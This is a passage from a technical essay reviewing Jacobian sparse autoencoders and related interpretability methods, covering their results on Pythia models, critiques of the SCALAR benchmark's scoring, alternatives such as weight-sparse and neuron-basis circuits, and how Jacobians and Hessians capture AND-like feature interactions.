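| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To get a derivative, we multiply the three numbers along each row and add up the rows. The derivatives of A with respect to red and square are both $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. The derivative of B with respect to red is 1, from the second unit, and its derivative with respect to square is 0 because the third unit is off. On a token where the third unit is on, the derivative of B with respect to square is −1.

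After training, the effects in the table are the same on every token, and only the slopes vary. So if two latents are both active on two tokens, and the derivative between the latents differs from one token to the other, some hidden unit's slope must also differ. An interaction with a third feature would also affect the Jacobian through a change in slope.

During training, the MLP receives the real activations $x$, whereas the definition of $f_s$ uses the first SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Farnik and colleagues originally passed $\hat{x}$ through the MLP and trained the second SAE on the output, so every change in the first SAE changed the second one's training data. Early in training, when $\hat{x}$ was still meaningless, the second SAE had nothing useful to learn from, and the Jacobian term passed the instability back to the first. They switched to $x$, which made training more stable.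 They also consider this more faithful to the model, since both SAEs now learn from activations the model produces.

The first SAE's reconstruction error still influences the MLP's output. The error doesn't belong to any latent, so the Jacobian has no column for it. A short list of strong edges can therefore look complete even when part of an output latent's activity comes from this error.

### Results on the Pythia models

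Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on the 70-, 160- and 410-million-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open language models released in 2023. They generally used 300 million tokens of text and $k = 32$. The dictionaries had 32 or 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions.

The closed form keeps the extra training time short. On the smallest model, with 100 million tokens, a pair of JSAEs took 72 minutes to train on one graphics card, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. Studying an MLP this way requires two SAEs in any case, and two ordinary ones would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 6 minutes. Farnik and colleagues describe the training time as about double, which compares the pair with a single SAE.

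The derivatives between active latents never become exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many exceed small thresholds, such as 0.01. On layer 15 of the largest model, averaged over 10 million tokens, JSAEs had far fewer derivatives above each threshold than ordinary SAEs. The smaller models showed the same pattern.

At low values of $\lambda$, the two SAEs behave like ordinary ones. Above 1, the reconstructions and the model's predictions get noticeably worse. In between, Farnik and colleagues found a range where the Jacobian is much sparser and the reconstructions are nearly as good. They chose 0.5 for the largest model and 1 for the others. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the middle layers did worse than the early and late ones, so the best value probably differs by layer.

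Almost all of the damage at high $\lambda$ occurs in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but the closed form suggests a possible one. The input decoder's columns have a fixed length, so the input SAE can reduce the derivatives only by changing its directions or its choice of active latents. The output encoder's rows can also shrink, which reduces every derivative but makes the output latents too small to reconstruct $y$ properly. Penalties on the latents themselves caused the same problem in early SAEs.

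To choose $\lambda$, Farnik and colleagues plotted sparsity against a score, averaged over the two SAEs, for how well the model still predicts text when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. If nearly all the damage is in the output SAE, the average shows only about half of that SAE's drop in score.

JSAE latents were about as interpretable as ordinary SAE latents on an automated measure. For this measure, a language model describes a latent based on passages that activate it, and a language model then uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages also activate the latent. According to the paper's announcement, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, JSAEs may have done slightly better, though perhaps not by a statistically significant margin, and the measure can be problematic.

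That caution is justified because Heap, Lawson and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that ordinary SAEs get roughly the same scores on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. The equal scores of Jacobian and ordinary SAEs do suggest that the penalty didn't make the latents harder to describe, but they are no evidence that the sparse connections are meaningful. Farnik and colleagues examined some of the pairs with the largest derivatives and found them generally interpretable.

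### The random-weights comparison

If JSAEs detect learned computation, they should find much less of it in an untrained network. Farnik and colleagues tested this by resetting the transformers' weights to random values and training SAEs and JSAEs on the resulting activations. The trained models had fewer Jacobian entries above each threshold, with both ordinary SAEs and JSAEs. Using a JSAE instead of an ordinary SAE also gave a proportionally larger improvement in the trained models. Farnik and colleagues conclude that language models acquire computational sparsity at least partly through training.

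In the online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the counts depend on the scale of the MLP's output. If training only multiplied that output by a small constant, every derivative would shrink by the same factor and fewer would exceed the threshold, even though the pattern of connections would be the same. The reader suggested measures that ignore overall scale, such as the ratio of the $L_1$ norm to the $L_2$ norm.

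Other norms help separate shrinking from sparsity. The $L_p$ norm raises each absolute value to the power $p$, adds them up and takes the $p$-th root. As $p$ grows, the largest entries count for more, and $L_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. The table shows two changes to an invented Jacobian with ten strong edges of 0.3 and 1,014 weak ones of 0.015.

| | entries above 0.01 | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_4$ | $L_\infty$ |
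|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1,024 | 18.2 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| every entry halved | 10 | 9.1 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| only the weak entries reduced, to 0.003 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Halving every entry and reducing the weak entries both lower the count from 1,024 to 10, but only the second change makes the Jacobian sparser. Halving every entry halves every norm. Reducing the weak entries cuts the $L_1$ norm by two thirds and leaves $L_4$ and $L_\infty$ almost unchanged.

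Farnik and colleagues anticipated the objection as it applies to the comparison between JSAEs and ordinary SAEs. An $L_1$ penalty could simply shrink all the derivatives, so they measured several norms of the Jacobian on layer 4 of the smallest model, averaged over a million tokens. They report that the Jacobian became slightly smaller overall, but that most of the change was an increase in sparsity, as in the last row of the table. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty works as intended, at least in one layer of a very small model.

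It doesn't answer the reader's objection about the comparison between trained and random networks, for which the paper gives only counts above thresholds. One of the authors agreed that more data would be useful and said they had considered dividing by the $L_2$ norm, but decided that it depends too much on the many small entries. The author thought $L_4$ or $L_\infty$ more promising. The author also said the comparison wasn't a central claim of the paper, although the abstract lists it among the findings.

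Derivatives differ enough in scale between networks to affect comparisons that use a fixed threshold. Farnik and colleagues computed the average size of the derivative for each pair of latents. The median pair had a value of 0.0087 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter model and 0.00068 in layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore close to the typical size in the smaller model but about 15 times the typical size in the larger one. Trained and random versions of the same model could easily differ by as much, in either direction.

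The larger improvement from JSAEs in trained models has the same problem, because it is also measured by counts. The reconstruction errors also grow with the square of the activations' scale, while the Jacobian doesn't, so the same $\lambda$ gives the derivatives more weight in a network with small activations. If trained and random networks have activations of different sizes, a fair comparison would need to tune $\lambda$ separately for each. I think the finding is plausible, but it remains unproven until someone repeats it with a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

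Even such a measure would depend on the units of individual features. The same reader imagined stretching a model's activations along one output feature's direction and then retraining the SAEs. The feature would be the same, but its latent would be larger, and so would all of that latent's derivatives with respect to the input latents. Dividing the whole Jacobian by one number can't correct for this, because the stretch changes only one row.

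Exact zeros would avoid the difficulty, since rescaling a feature doesn't change which derivatives are zero. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses exact zeros to study what a sparse Jacobian can reveal in principle. It assumes that an unknown function generates the data from hidden variables, and it counts a hidden variable as connected to an observed one if the derivative of the observed variable with respect to the hidden one is nonzero for at least one input. Penalizing the number of connections is then enough to recover the pattern of connections, up to relabelling the hidden variables. The penalty also separates the hidden variables that two observations share from those that affect only one. Recovering every hidden variable individually requires the pattern to be sufficiently varied.

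These results give some theoretical support to the idea that sparse derivatives can identify the right features. They don't apply directly to JSAEs, because Zheng and colleagues assume that the function is smooth and never maps two sets of hidden variables to the same data. TopK violates both assumptions, since latents can jump to zero and input latents below the top $k$ don't affect the output. Because the active derivatives in a JSAE are never exactly zero, researchers also need a threshold to decide which count as edges.

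### Gated MLPs and other limits

JSAEs cover one MLP at a time, so they can't trace a feature through several layers or across an attention head. Farnik and colleagues also rely on TopK for the efficient calculation, and they note that TopK SAEs sometimes learn latents that are active on a large share of tokens. The more serious restriction for current use is that the closed form applies to MLPs of the kind in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most language models of recent years use gated MLPs, which compute

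$$W_2\left[\sigma(W_g x) \odot (W_u x)\right]$$

Here two matrices each produce a vector of hidden values, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. Farnik and colleagues expected the extension to be fairly easy, and the calculus supports them. By the product rule, the middle of the closed form becomes a sum of two terms:

$$W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2 \left[\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big)\, W_g + \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma(W_g x)\big)\, W_u\right] W_x^{\text{dec}}$$

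This needs one more matrix multiplication than before and is no harder to compute for 32 active latents on each side.

The result is much less certain to be as sparse. In an ungated ReLU unit, the slope is 0 or 1 and changes only when the unit crosses its threshold. In a gated unit, a feature's contribution through $W_u$ is multiplied by $\sigma(W_g x)$, which changes whenever the gate's input does. The derivative between two latents can therefore vary continuously with the other features on the token, and a JSAE would have to keep it small across all of those values. A participant in the online discussion also mentioned evidence that transcoders do worse on gated models, and suggested that JSAEs might too.

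No JSAE for a gated MLP appears to have been published by October 2026. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for the sparsity of interactions between SAEs in small language models, reuses the original derivation. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses a Jacobian when training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, which has gated MLPs, but for a different purpose. It averages the derivatives from one layer to the model's final block over 1,000 prompts, and uses the result to separate 1,536 "live" directions in the activations from 768 "quiet" ones. This is closer to how Bushnaq and colleagues discarded directions with little downstream effect than to a JSAE. The averaged Jacobian measures how much a direction matters later in the model, but it doesn't provide edges between individual features.

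## Whether sparse derivatives give graphs with few necessary edges

Many small derivatives can add up to a large effect, even if each one suggests that its edge can be cut. In the invented Jacobian used above to compare norms, each of the 32 output latents has about 32 weak edges of 0.015. If all the inputs have strength 1 and push in the same direction, those weak edges together contribute about 0.48 to the latent, more than a strong edge of 0.3. To find out whether a graph needs its weak edges, researchers have to cut them and measure what changes.

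### Cutting edges in order of strength

*SCALAR* does this for pairs of SAEs at two places in a model. It scores every possible edge with integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from zero to the latents' actual values, and takes the root mean square of the scores over 576 points in the training text. It then keeps the $n$ highest-scoring edges and cuts the rest.

To compute an output latent in the reduced graph, they set to zero every input latent with no remaining edge to it, decode the others, run the result through the MLP and encode it again. They do this separately for each output latent, because each has its own inputs. They then put the output latents back into the model and measure how far its predictions have moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

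The absolute score is the area under the curve of divergence against $n$, so lower is better. The relative score divides this area by the number of possible edges between the two dictionaries. This is meant to allow comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes, since a small, densely connected pair can have a low absolute score. But adding latents that never activate lowers the relative score without making the graph any simpler.

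The main experiments use a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Each ordinary dictionary has 512 latents, so a pair of dictionaries has 262,144 possible edges. Graphs that keep more than a quarter of these edges take up three quarters of the horizontal axis, while graphs with fewer than 1,024 edges take up 0.4%. The score therefore depends mostly on graphs far too large to read.

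### What the Jacobian penalty gains

The researchers trained JSAEs across each MLP with twelve penalty strengths and reported the one with the best score in each layer. The last column of the table comes from a variant of the test that compares the reduced graph with the same SAE pair before any cutting, instead of with the original model. (The percentages in that column are calculated from the published scores, again using the best penalty for each layer.)

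| layer | TopK score | JSAE score | improvement | improvement relative to the uncut pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 977 | 6,860 | −602% | 77% |
| 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% | 81% |
| 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 9.55% | 91% |
| 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | −14.07% | −46% |

The paper gives the overall improvement as 8.54%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. It lists the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and those for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000. Adding the printed numbers without their units gives an improvement of exactly 8.54%. With the units included, the total falls from about 348,500 to 344,800, an improvement of 1%. This drop is smaller than the stated uncertainty for layer 2 alone, which is about 6,000, so this experiment shows no overall advantage for JSAEs.

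The −602% at layer 0 matters less than it seems because that layer's scores are tiny with either method. The researchers suspect that even their weakest penalty was too strong there. That explanation fits layer 3 less well, since stronger penalties mostly made its results worse, and they suggest that this kind of sparsification may not work well on some layers.

The last column is more favourable to the penalty, which greatly reduced the damage from cutting edges in layers 0 to 2, as it should. But there is a tradeoff between better reconstruction and fewer necessary edges. The penalty that gave the 91% improvement in layer 2 also worsened the ordinary score from 157,000 to 403,000. An output SAE that produced the same vector on every token would do perfectly on the variant test, because cutting its edges would change nothing. The tradeoff was better in layer 1, where one penalty reduced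 the damage by 81% while making the ordinary score only 15% worse.

### Beyond a single MLP

In a transformer, the MLP is part of a feedforward block that also has a normalisation step and a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. The usual normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of an activation vector and divides by its standard deviation, so every output number depends on every input number. The researchers considered LayerNorm's Jacobian too large to compute during training, so they fine-tuned their model to use DynamicTanh instead, which applies a scaled tanh to each number separately and so has a diagonal Jacobian. This let them derive a closed form for the Jacobian of the whole block, but their JSAE results are for the MLP alone.

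LayerNorm is probably less of an obstacle than they suggest. By ordinary calculus, a small change in the direction $v$ changes its output by

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\gamma \odot \left(v - \overline{v} - \hat{x}\,\overline{\hat{x}v}\right)$$

per unit of change, where bars denote averages over the vector's entries, $\hat{x}$ is the normalised activation, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\gamma$ holds the layer's learned scales. A JSAE needs this only for the decoder directions of the active input latents. That takes a few averages per latent, and there is no need to store the full matrix.

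The JSAE method doesn't extend to whole transformer blocks because attention lets a latent on one token affect latents on every later token, which makes the Jacobian far larger. For a 1,024-token text in GPT-2 Small, the full Jacobian would take up about 2.25 terabytes. Keeping only 32 active latents per token still leaves roughly half a billion possible edges, about 500 times as many as for an MLP.

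### Sharing latents between layers

*SCALAR* introduces Staircase SAEs, which avoid computing derivatives. Much of the information an SAE represents passes through a block unchanged on the skip connection. If two separately trained SAEs divide that information up differently, one input latent may need edges to several output latents just to carry it across unchanged. A Staircase SAE reuses all the latents from earlier layers and adds 512 new ones. The layers share encoder and decoder weights but have their own biases, so a layer can turn off unneeded latents. In the toy model, 55 to 75% of the latents active in a layer came from earlier layers.

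The reported improvements in relative score are large, at 59.67% across feedforward blocks and 63.15% across transformer blocks. Most of this comes from the division. The later dictionaries are bigger, so there are more possible edges to divide by, but the curves for both methods stop at 262,144 edges. The table shows what this does across transformer blocks. (The last row is calculated from the number of possible edges.)

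| | block 0 | block 1 | block 2 | block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible edges, as a multiple of TopK | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| improvement in absolute score | 7% | −65% | −107% | −126% |
| improvement in relative score | 53% | 73% | 83% | 89% |
| relative improvement if absolute scores were equal | 50% | 83% | 92% | 95% |

After block 0, Staircase SAEs do worse than the division alone would predict. Across feedforward blocks, where the number of possible edges doubles, they clearly help in block 0 and are slightly worse elsewhere. Their published totals leave out the units. With the units included, the absolute score improves by 3% instead of the reported 19% across feedforward blocks, and gets 64% worse instead of the reported 29% across transformer blocks.

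The check on GPT-2 Small has the same problem. It covers feedforward blocks in three layers, with three prompts and at most a million edges out of about 600 million, and it doesn't include JSAEs. The relative score improved by 38.7%, less than the 50% that comes from doubling the possible edges, and the absolute score was worse in all three layers. Staircase latents were about as interpretable as TopK latents in a blind comparison, where human judges preferred Staircase 342 times, TopK 348 times and neither 310 times. These experiments don't show that sharing latents gives smaller graphs beyond the first block, though it is still a sensible idea for features that pass straight through.

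### Connections that are exactly zero

Another approach is to decide during training which connections exist. An early, informal experiment on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model tried this with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the activations at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. If we ignore normalisation and attention, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is a fixed weight, the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later one's encoder direction. A learned mask sets most of these weights to zero.

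This is a stricter kind of sparsity than a JSAE's. Each latent has the same few inputs on every token, and identifying edges requires no threshold. This sparsity also simplifies the search for ANDs, because each latent takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Features can therefore interact only in the latent's activation function, apart from any effect they have on normalisation or attention.

The results were too rough to support firm conclusions. Reconstruction improved as the mask allowed more connections, and many of the connections looked interpretable, but the most closely examined run still had about 100 connections per latent. Many latents also stopped activating, including in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way. Narrow latents were another problem, because a later latent that depends on "animal" may have to take "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" as separate inputs. This makes its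 list of inputs long even if the model uses a single direction for "animal".

A short list of edges can also describe a computation the model doesn't perform. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. If one step computes B from A and the next computes C from B, a cross-layer transcoder can learn to compute C directly from A. Its output is correct, but the intermediate step is missing from the graph.

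Training the language model itself with sparse connections avoids the need for a replacement. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero and then pruned the model separately for each of several simple tasks. The remaining circuits often had neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage of this approach over JSAEs is certainty that the interactions are sparse, and the main drawback is that such models are very expensive to train. A replication described in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but found evidence that the pruned circuits differ from the model's real computations.

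### Neurons instead of learned features

All of these methods except weight-sparse training rest on the assumption that drawing a graph requires learning a new set of features first. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make that less obvious in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, using the MLP's hidden units instead of its output, which earlier comparisons had used. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and circuits of SAE latents were no smaller.

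Even starting from only the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 of up to 500,000 possible edges to recover 80% of the behaviour. This may be far more than necessary, since 200 neurons have fewer than 20,000 possible connections among themselves. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, but the gap suggests that ranking individual edges is a poor way to find a small graph.

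Their scoring method also hides multiplicative interactions. When a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, the method gives each of them half the credit. For $ab$ with both inputs at 1, $a$ and $b$ each receive 0.5, the same as they would for the sum $(a+b)/2$, so the resulting graph can't show whether the model multiplies the inputs or adds them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treated the MLP as its own transcoder. A sparsified MLP keeps only the most active neurons on each token, about 50, and sets the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate features. Zeroing the other neurons makes the activations exactly sparse but leaves the connections dense, because every active neuron still takes the whole activation vector as input. With one small trained linear correction, sparsified MLPs preserved the model's predictions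 better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

They then compared 13 published transcoders with the neurons they were meant to replace. Many transcoder latents were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for about half or more of all latent activations. The share rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

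The other latents had little connection to the MLP's derivatives. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone reached the same value, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. This is a serious problem for any graph that takes its edges from a transcoder. It doesn't affect JSAEs in the same way, because they differentiate the original MLP and use the dictionaries only to choose directions.

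Latents that were not neuron copies were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. This evidence depends on dictionary size, since neuron copies made up 78% of the reappearing latents in a dictionary of 32,000 but 48% in a dictionary of a million.

Dictionaries can have difficulty recovering known neurons even in favourable conditions. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. They could reproduce individual predictions with a median of 12 neurons. They also trained dictionaries of the right size and sparsity on one layer. The cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest latent averaged 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for an SAE on the MLP's output. JSAEs use that kind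 of SAE on the output side, so their graphs could have few edges and still connect the wrong units.

Conjunctions are the best argument for keeping learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular pairs of adjacent words, so that each feature is an AND of two neighbouring tokens. The target pair appeared in 76% of the texts that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent, but in almost none of those for the best neuron. They also found that Gemma 3 4B represented "red" in one prompt with three neurons that each respond to several things, whereas the transcoder had cleaner latents for "red" that combined two to four neurons. They are unsure whether the model uses such features. Neurons are therefore a good first place to look for an AND-like feature, but failing to find one there doesn't rule it out.

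### Losing half of an AND

Ranking edges individually causes a problem with ANDs. The table shows the effect of cutting the edge from $b$ when two features are both on. The scores are integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and all the values follow from the formulas.

| latent | score of $a$ | score of $b$ | value before cutting $b$ | value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
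| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+b-2.2)$ | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $\min(1,\ a+b)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

For the sum, the score of $b$ correctly predicts the loss from cutting its edge. In the AND in the second row, $b$ has half the weight of $a$ and therefore half the score, so a cutoff of 0.4 keeps $a$ and drops $b$. The latent then stays at zero. The edge from $a$ still counts towards the size of the graph, but it has no effect unless the edge from $b$ is restored. In the OR-like case, the cut causes no loss.

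*SCALAR* ranks edges in this way, so its curves can overstate how many edges an AND needs. If the input side has a combined "red square" latent, which the Jacobian penalty also favours, one edge can be enough. Recomputing the scores after each round of cuts would at least show that the edge from $a$ had become useless.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, address a similar problem in circuits made of larger components, such as attention heads and whole MLPs. They test each edge in two ways. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one edge's signal with its value on an altered text. Denoising starts from the altered text and restores one edge's normal signal. With an AND, noising either input removes the effect, but restoring one input alone does nothing. With an OR, noising one input alone does nothing, but restoring either input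 brings back the effect. With a sum, both tests detect the edge. Chen and colleagues use these patterns to label the edges of a circuit.

If "altered" means switching both features off, noising the edge from $a$ measures $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$, and denoising it measures $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$. The first minus the second is the mixed difference, so the labels are a coarse version of it. The labels assume that every gate is an AND, an OR or a sum. "Red but not square" is none of these. Its edge from "red" would pass only the denoising test and look like part of an OR, while its edge from "square" would pass only the noising test and look like part of an AND.

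## From the Jacobian to the Hessian between features

A derivative between two latents predicts how the output latent changes when the input latent switches off, but only if the output responds nearly linearly. Farnik and colleagues tested whether it usually does. Their results suggest so for single edges, but don't show whether two edges act jointly.

### Moving one latent at a time

Each test started from the latents active on a real token, varied one input latent while keeping the others fixed, and recorded one output latent. Each curve ran from 0 to at least 5, a wide range given that the median active latent has a value of 2.5. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were jump-like, meaning that the output stays at zero up to some point, may jump there, and then follows a straight line. Most of the remaining 2% bent gently. JSAEs gave noticeably more straight lines than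 ordinary SAEs.

A second test covered 10 million pairs of latents in layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from the input latent and compared the size of the resulting change in the output latent with the size of the derivative. The two agreed almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. In most of the exceptions, the derivative was close to zero but the output changed a lot. These were mainly jump-like curves where the input started just above the jump, so subtracting 1 switched the output latent off.

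The exceptions are rare among all pairs, at about 24 of the 1,024 active pairs on an average token, but they are not rare compared with the number of strong edges. The median pair in this layer has a derivative of about 0.0007, so for most pairs the test only shows that an almost absent edge has almost no effect. A graph that keeps only the largest derivatives would leave out most of the exceptions, even though cutting them can switch an output latent off.

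### A product passes the test

The product $ab$ is the simplest interaction that this method can't detect. With $b$ fixed at 2, the function is the straight line $2a$, so subtracting 1 from $a$ lowers the output by 2, exactly as the derivative predicts. The function is also linear in $b$ when $a$ is fixed, so a pure conjunction passes both tests.

A function of 32 latents that is linear in all of them together has 33 coefficients, one for each latent plus a constant. A function that is only linear in each latent separately can have a different coefficient for every subset of the latents, or about 4.3 billion in total. Varying one latent at a time doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of function.

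An AND built from a ReLU gate does nearly as well. When $b = 1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.2)$ is zero until $a$ reaches 0.2 and then rises linearly, so it would count as jump-like. If $a$ starts at 2.5, subtracting 1 lowers the output by 1, again as the derivative predicts. The 10% of jump-like curves could therefore include many ANDs.

Farnik and colleagues also plot second derivatives, which are close to zero for the vast majority of curves. But each curve has only one input, so these derivatives are the diagonal entries of the Hessian. The product $ab$ also has zeros on the diagonal, even though its mixed derivative is 1. They conclude that the MLP is approximately linear between JSAE latents, but their evidence supports the narrower claim that it is approximately linear in each latent separately.

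Researchers could easily run a joint version of the test by subtracting 1 from two latents at once and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. For $ab$, these differ by 1. Testing every pair of active latents on a token takes 529 passes through a single MLP: one with no change, 32 with one latent changed and 496 with two.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a related measure for a model's behaviour. It keeps random subsets of a set of SAE features and fits a sum of individual feature effects to the model's responses. The score is the share of variance this sum leaves unexplained, so a score of 0.05 means that individual effects explain 95%.

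A low score doesn't rule out an AND. Suppose the behaviour is exactly the AND of two features, and each is kept independently with probability $p$. The unexplained share is then $(1-p)/(1+p)$, by the definition of the measure. This is a third when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 5% when $p$ is 0.9, because one feature's effect is nearly constant if the other is almost always present.

### How much the derivatives vary

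If an output latent were a weighted sum of the input latents, its derivatives would be the same on every token. Farnik and colleagues measured how much these derivatives vary over 10,000 web documents. The table gives each quantity's median over pairs of latents.

| model and layer | average size of the derivative | standard deviation across tokens | tokens on which both latents are active |
|---|---|---|---|
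| 70 million parameters, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 | 3 |
| 160 million parameters, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 | 2 |
| 410 million parameters, layer 15 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 | 6 |

The standard deviation is about a quarter of the typical size in the two smaller models and 38% in the largest. These figures are rough because many pairs appeared together on only two or three tokens.

A derivative can vary because the output curves along the input latent itself, but the straight lines in the first test suggest that this effect is usually small. If so, most of the variation must come either from other latents on the token, which would be an interaction, or from the input SAE's reconstruction error. Together, the two results suggest interactions, but they don't show which latents are responsible, or whether a derivative changed because of one strong interaction or many weak ones.

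A constant derivative isn't evidence against an AND either, since a ReLU gate has the same slope on every token where it is active.

Products should behave differently, because the derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, which should rise and fall with the output. In a small sample from the smallest model, Farnik and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 between derivatives and the activations of the latents they connect, which is mild evidence that pure products are uncommon in that model.

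### The largest edges

Farnik and colleagues ranked pairs of latents by the average size of their derivative and published examples for five of the top 32 pairs in layer 15 of the largest model. In one pair, both latents activate just before "'t", on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn". In another, both respond to "non-". A third pair responds to pieces of German names, and a fourth to food service. In the fifth, the input latent responds weakly to "there" and strongly to a following verb such as "may" or "would", while the output latent responds to both.

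Multiplying the derivative by the input latent's activation gives a rough estimate of how much of the output comes from that input. The table does this for the example with the largest derivative in each pair. (The products are calculated from the published peak values, on the assumption that the peaks in each example fall on the same token.)

| what the latents respond to | derivative | input latent | derivative × input | output latent |
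|---|---|---|---|---|
| just before "'t" | 0.40 | 19.4 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| "non-" | 0.25 | 16.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| food service | 0.23 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| German names | 0.28 | 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| "there" and a following verb | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 4.7 |

In the first two rows, one input accounts for the whole output, so these edges look like copying. If recognising "non-" required an AND, the model had computed it before this MLP. In the last row, the input supplies only about 4% of the output, and other latents must supply the rest. In another example for the same pair, the input latent is at 7.6 and supplies about 2.5 of the output's 4.6. The output stays high whether this input is weak or strong, which resembles a sum or an OR more than an AND.

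The training objective may favour copies, since the Jacobian penalty counts two edges for an AND but only one for a copy. If a single combined input latent replaces $n$ orthogonal features, the penalty on their AND falls from $n$ to $\sqrt{n}$, so the incentive to combine features grows with $n$. The five examples fit this inference from the loss, but they are weak evidence for it, because ranking pairs by the size of their derivative would favour copies however the SAEs were trained. A fair test would compare them with the top pairs from ordinary SAEs.

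### The formula for a mixed derivative

Measuring interactions directly requires the mixed derivatives, which follow from the closed form of the Jacobian. Let $A = W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2$ hold the effect of each hidden unit on each output latent, and let $B = W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}$ hold the effect of each input latent on each hidden unit. Then

$$J_{ij} = \sum_\ell A_{i\ell}\,\sigma'(z_\ell)\,B_{\ell j}$$

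Only the slope $\sigma'(z_\ell)$ depends on the input. Raising input latent $j'$ slightly changes $z_\ell$ at the rate $B_{\ell j'}$, so differentiating again gives

$$H_{i,jj'} = \sum_\ell A_{i\ell}\,\sigma''(z_\ell)\,B_{\ell j}\,B_{\ell j'}$$

Farnik and colleagues don't give this formula, but it follows from differentiating the Jacobian once. A hidden unit contributes to the interaction if both input latents affect it, it affects the output latent, and its input lies where $\sigma$ is curved.

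With 32 active latents on each side, the Hessian has $32^3 = 32{,}768$ entries per token. Since the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, 15,872 of these are distinct mixed derivatives. Whole dictionaries of 32,000 latents would have about 33 trillion entries, so measuring most of them even once would take a great deal of text.

The computation for a single token is small. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 1,024 numbers in each activation vector and 4,096 hidden units in each MLP. Computing $A$ and $B$ for the active latents takes about 268 million multiplications, which a JSAE does anyway, and the Hessian adds about 71 million. Memory is a bigger constraint, because the products $B_{\ell j}B_{\ell j'}$ come to 2.2 million numbers per token. A batch of 1,000 tokens would need about 9 gigabytes unless the software processes the products in pieces.

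The size of the result depends heavily on which hidden units are near their thresholds. Pythia uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, whose second derivative is $2 - z^2$ times the standard normal density:

| input to the hidden unit, $z$ | 0 | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma''(z)$ | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

Units with inputs close to zero therefore dominate the Hessian, but these needn't be the units that compute the important ANDs. A unit that computes a clear AND may have an input far above the threshold when both features are present. For example, let $z = 4a + 4b - 4.8$, which is 3.2 when both features are on, −0.8 when one is on and −4.8 when neither is. The mixed difference of the unit's output is 3.54, a strong AND. But its mixed derivative at (1,1), the one setting where the AND is active, is $16 \times (-0.0196)$, or about −0.31, so the Hessian has the wrong sign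 there.

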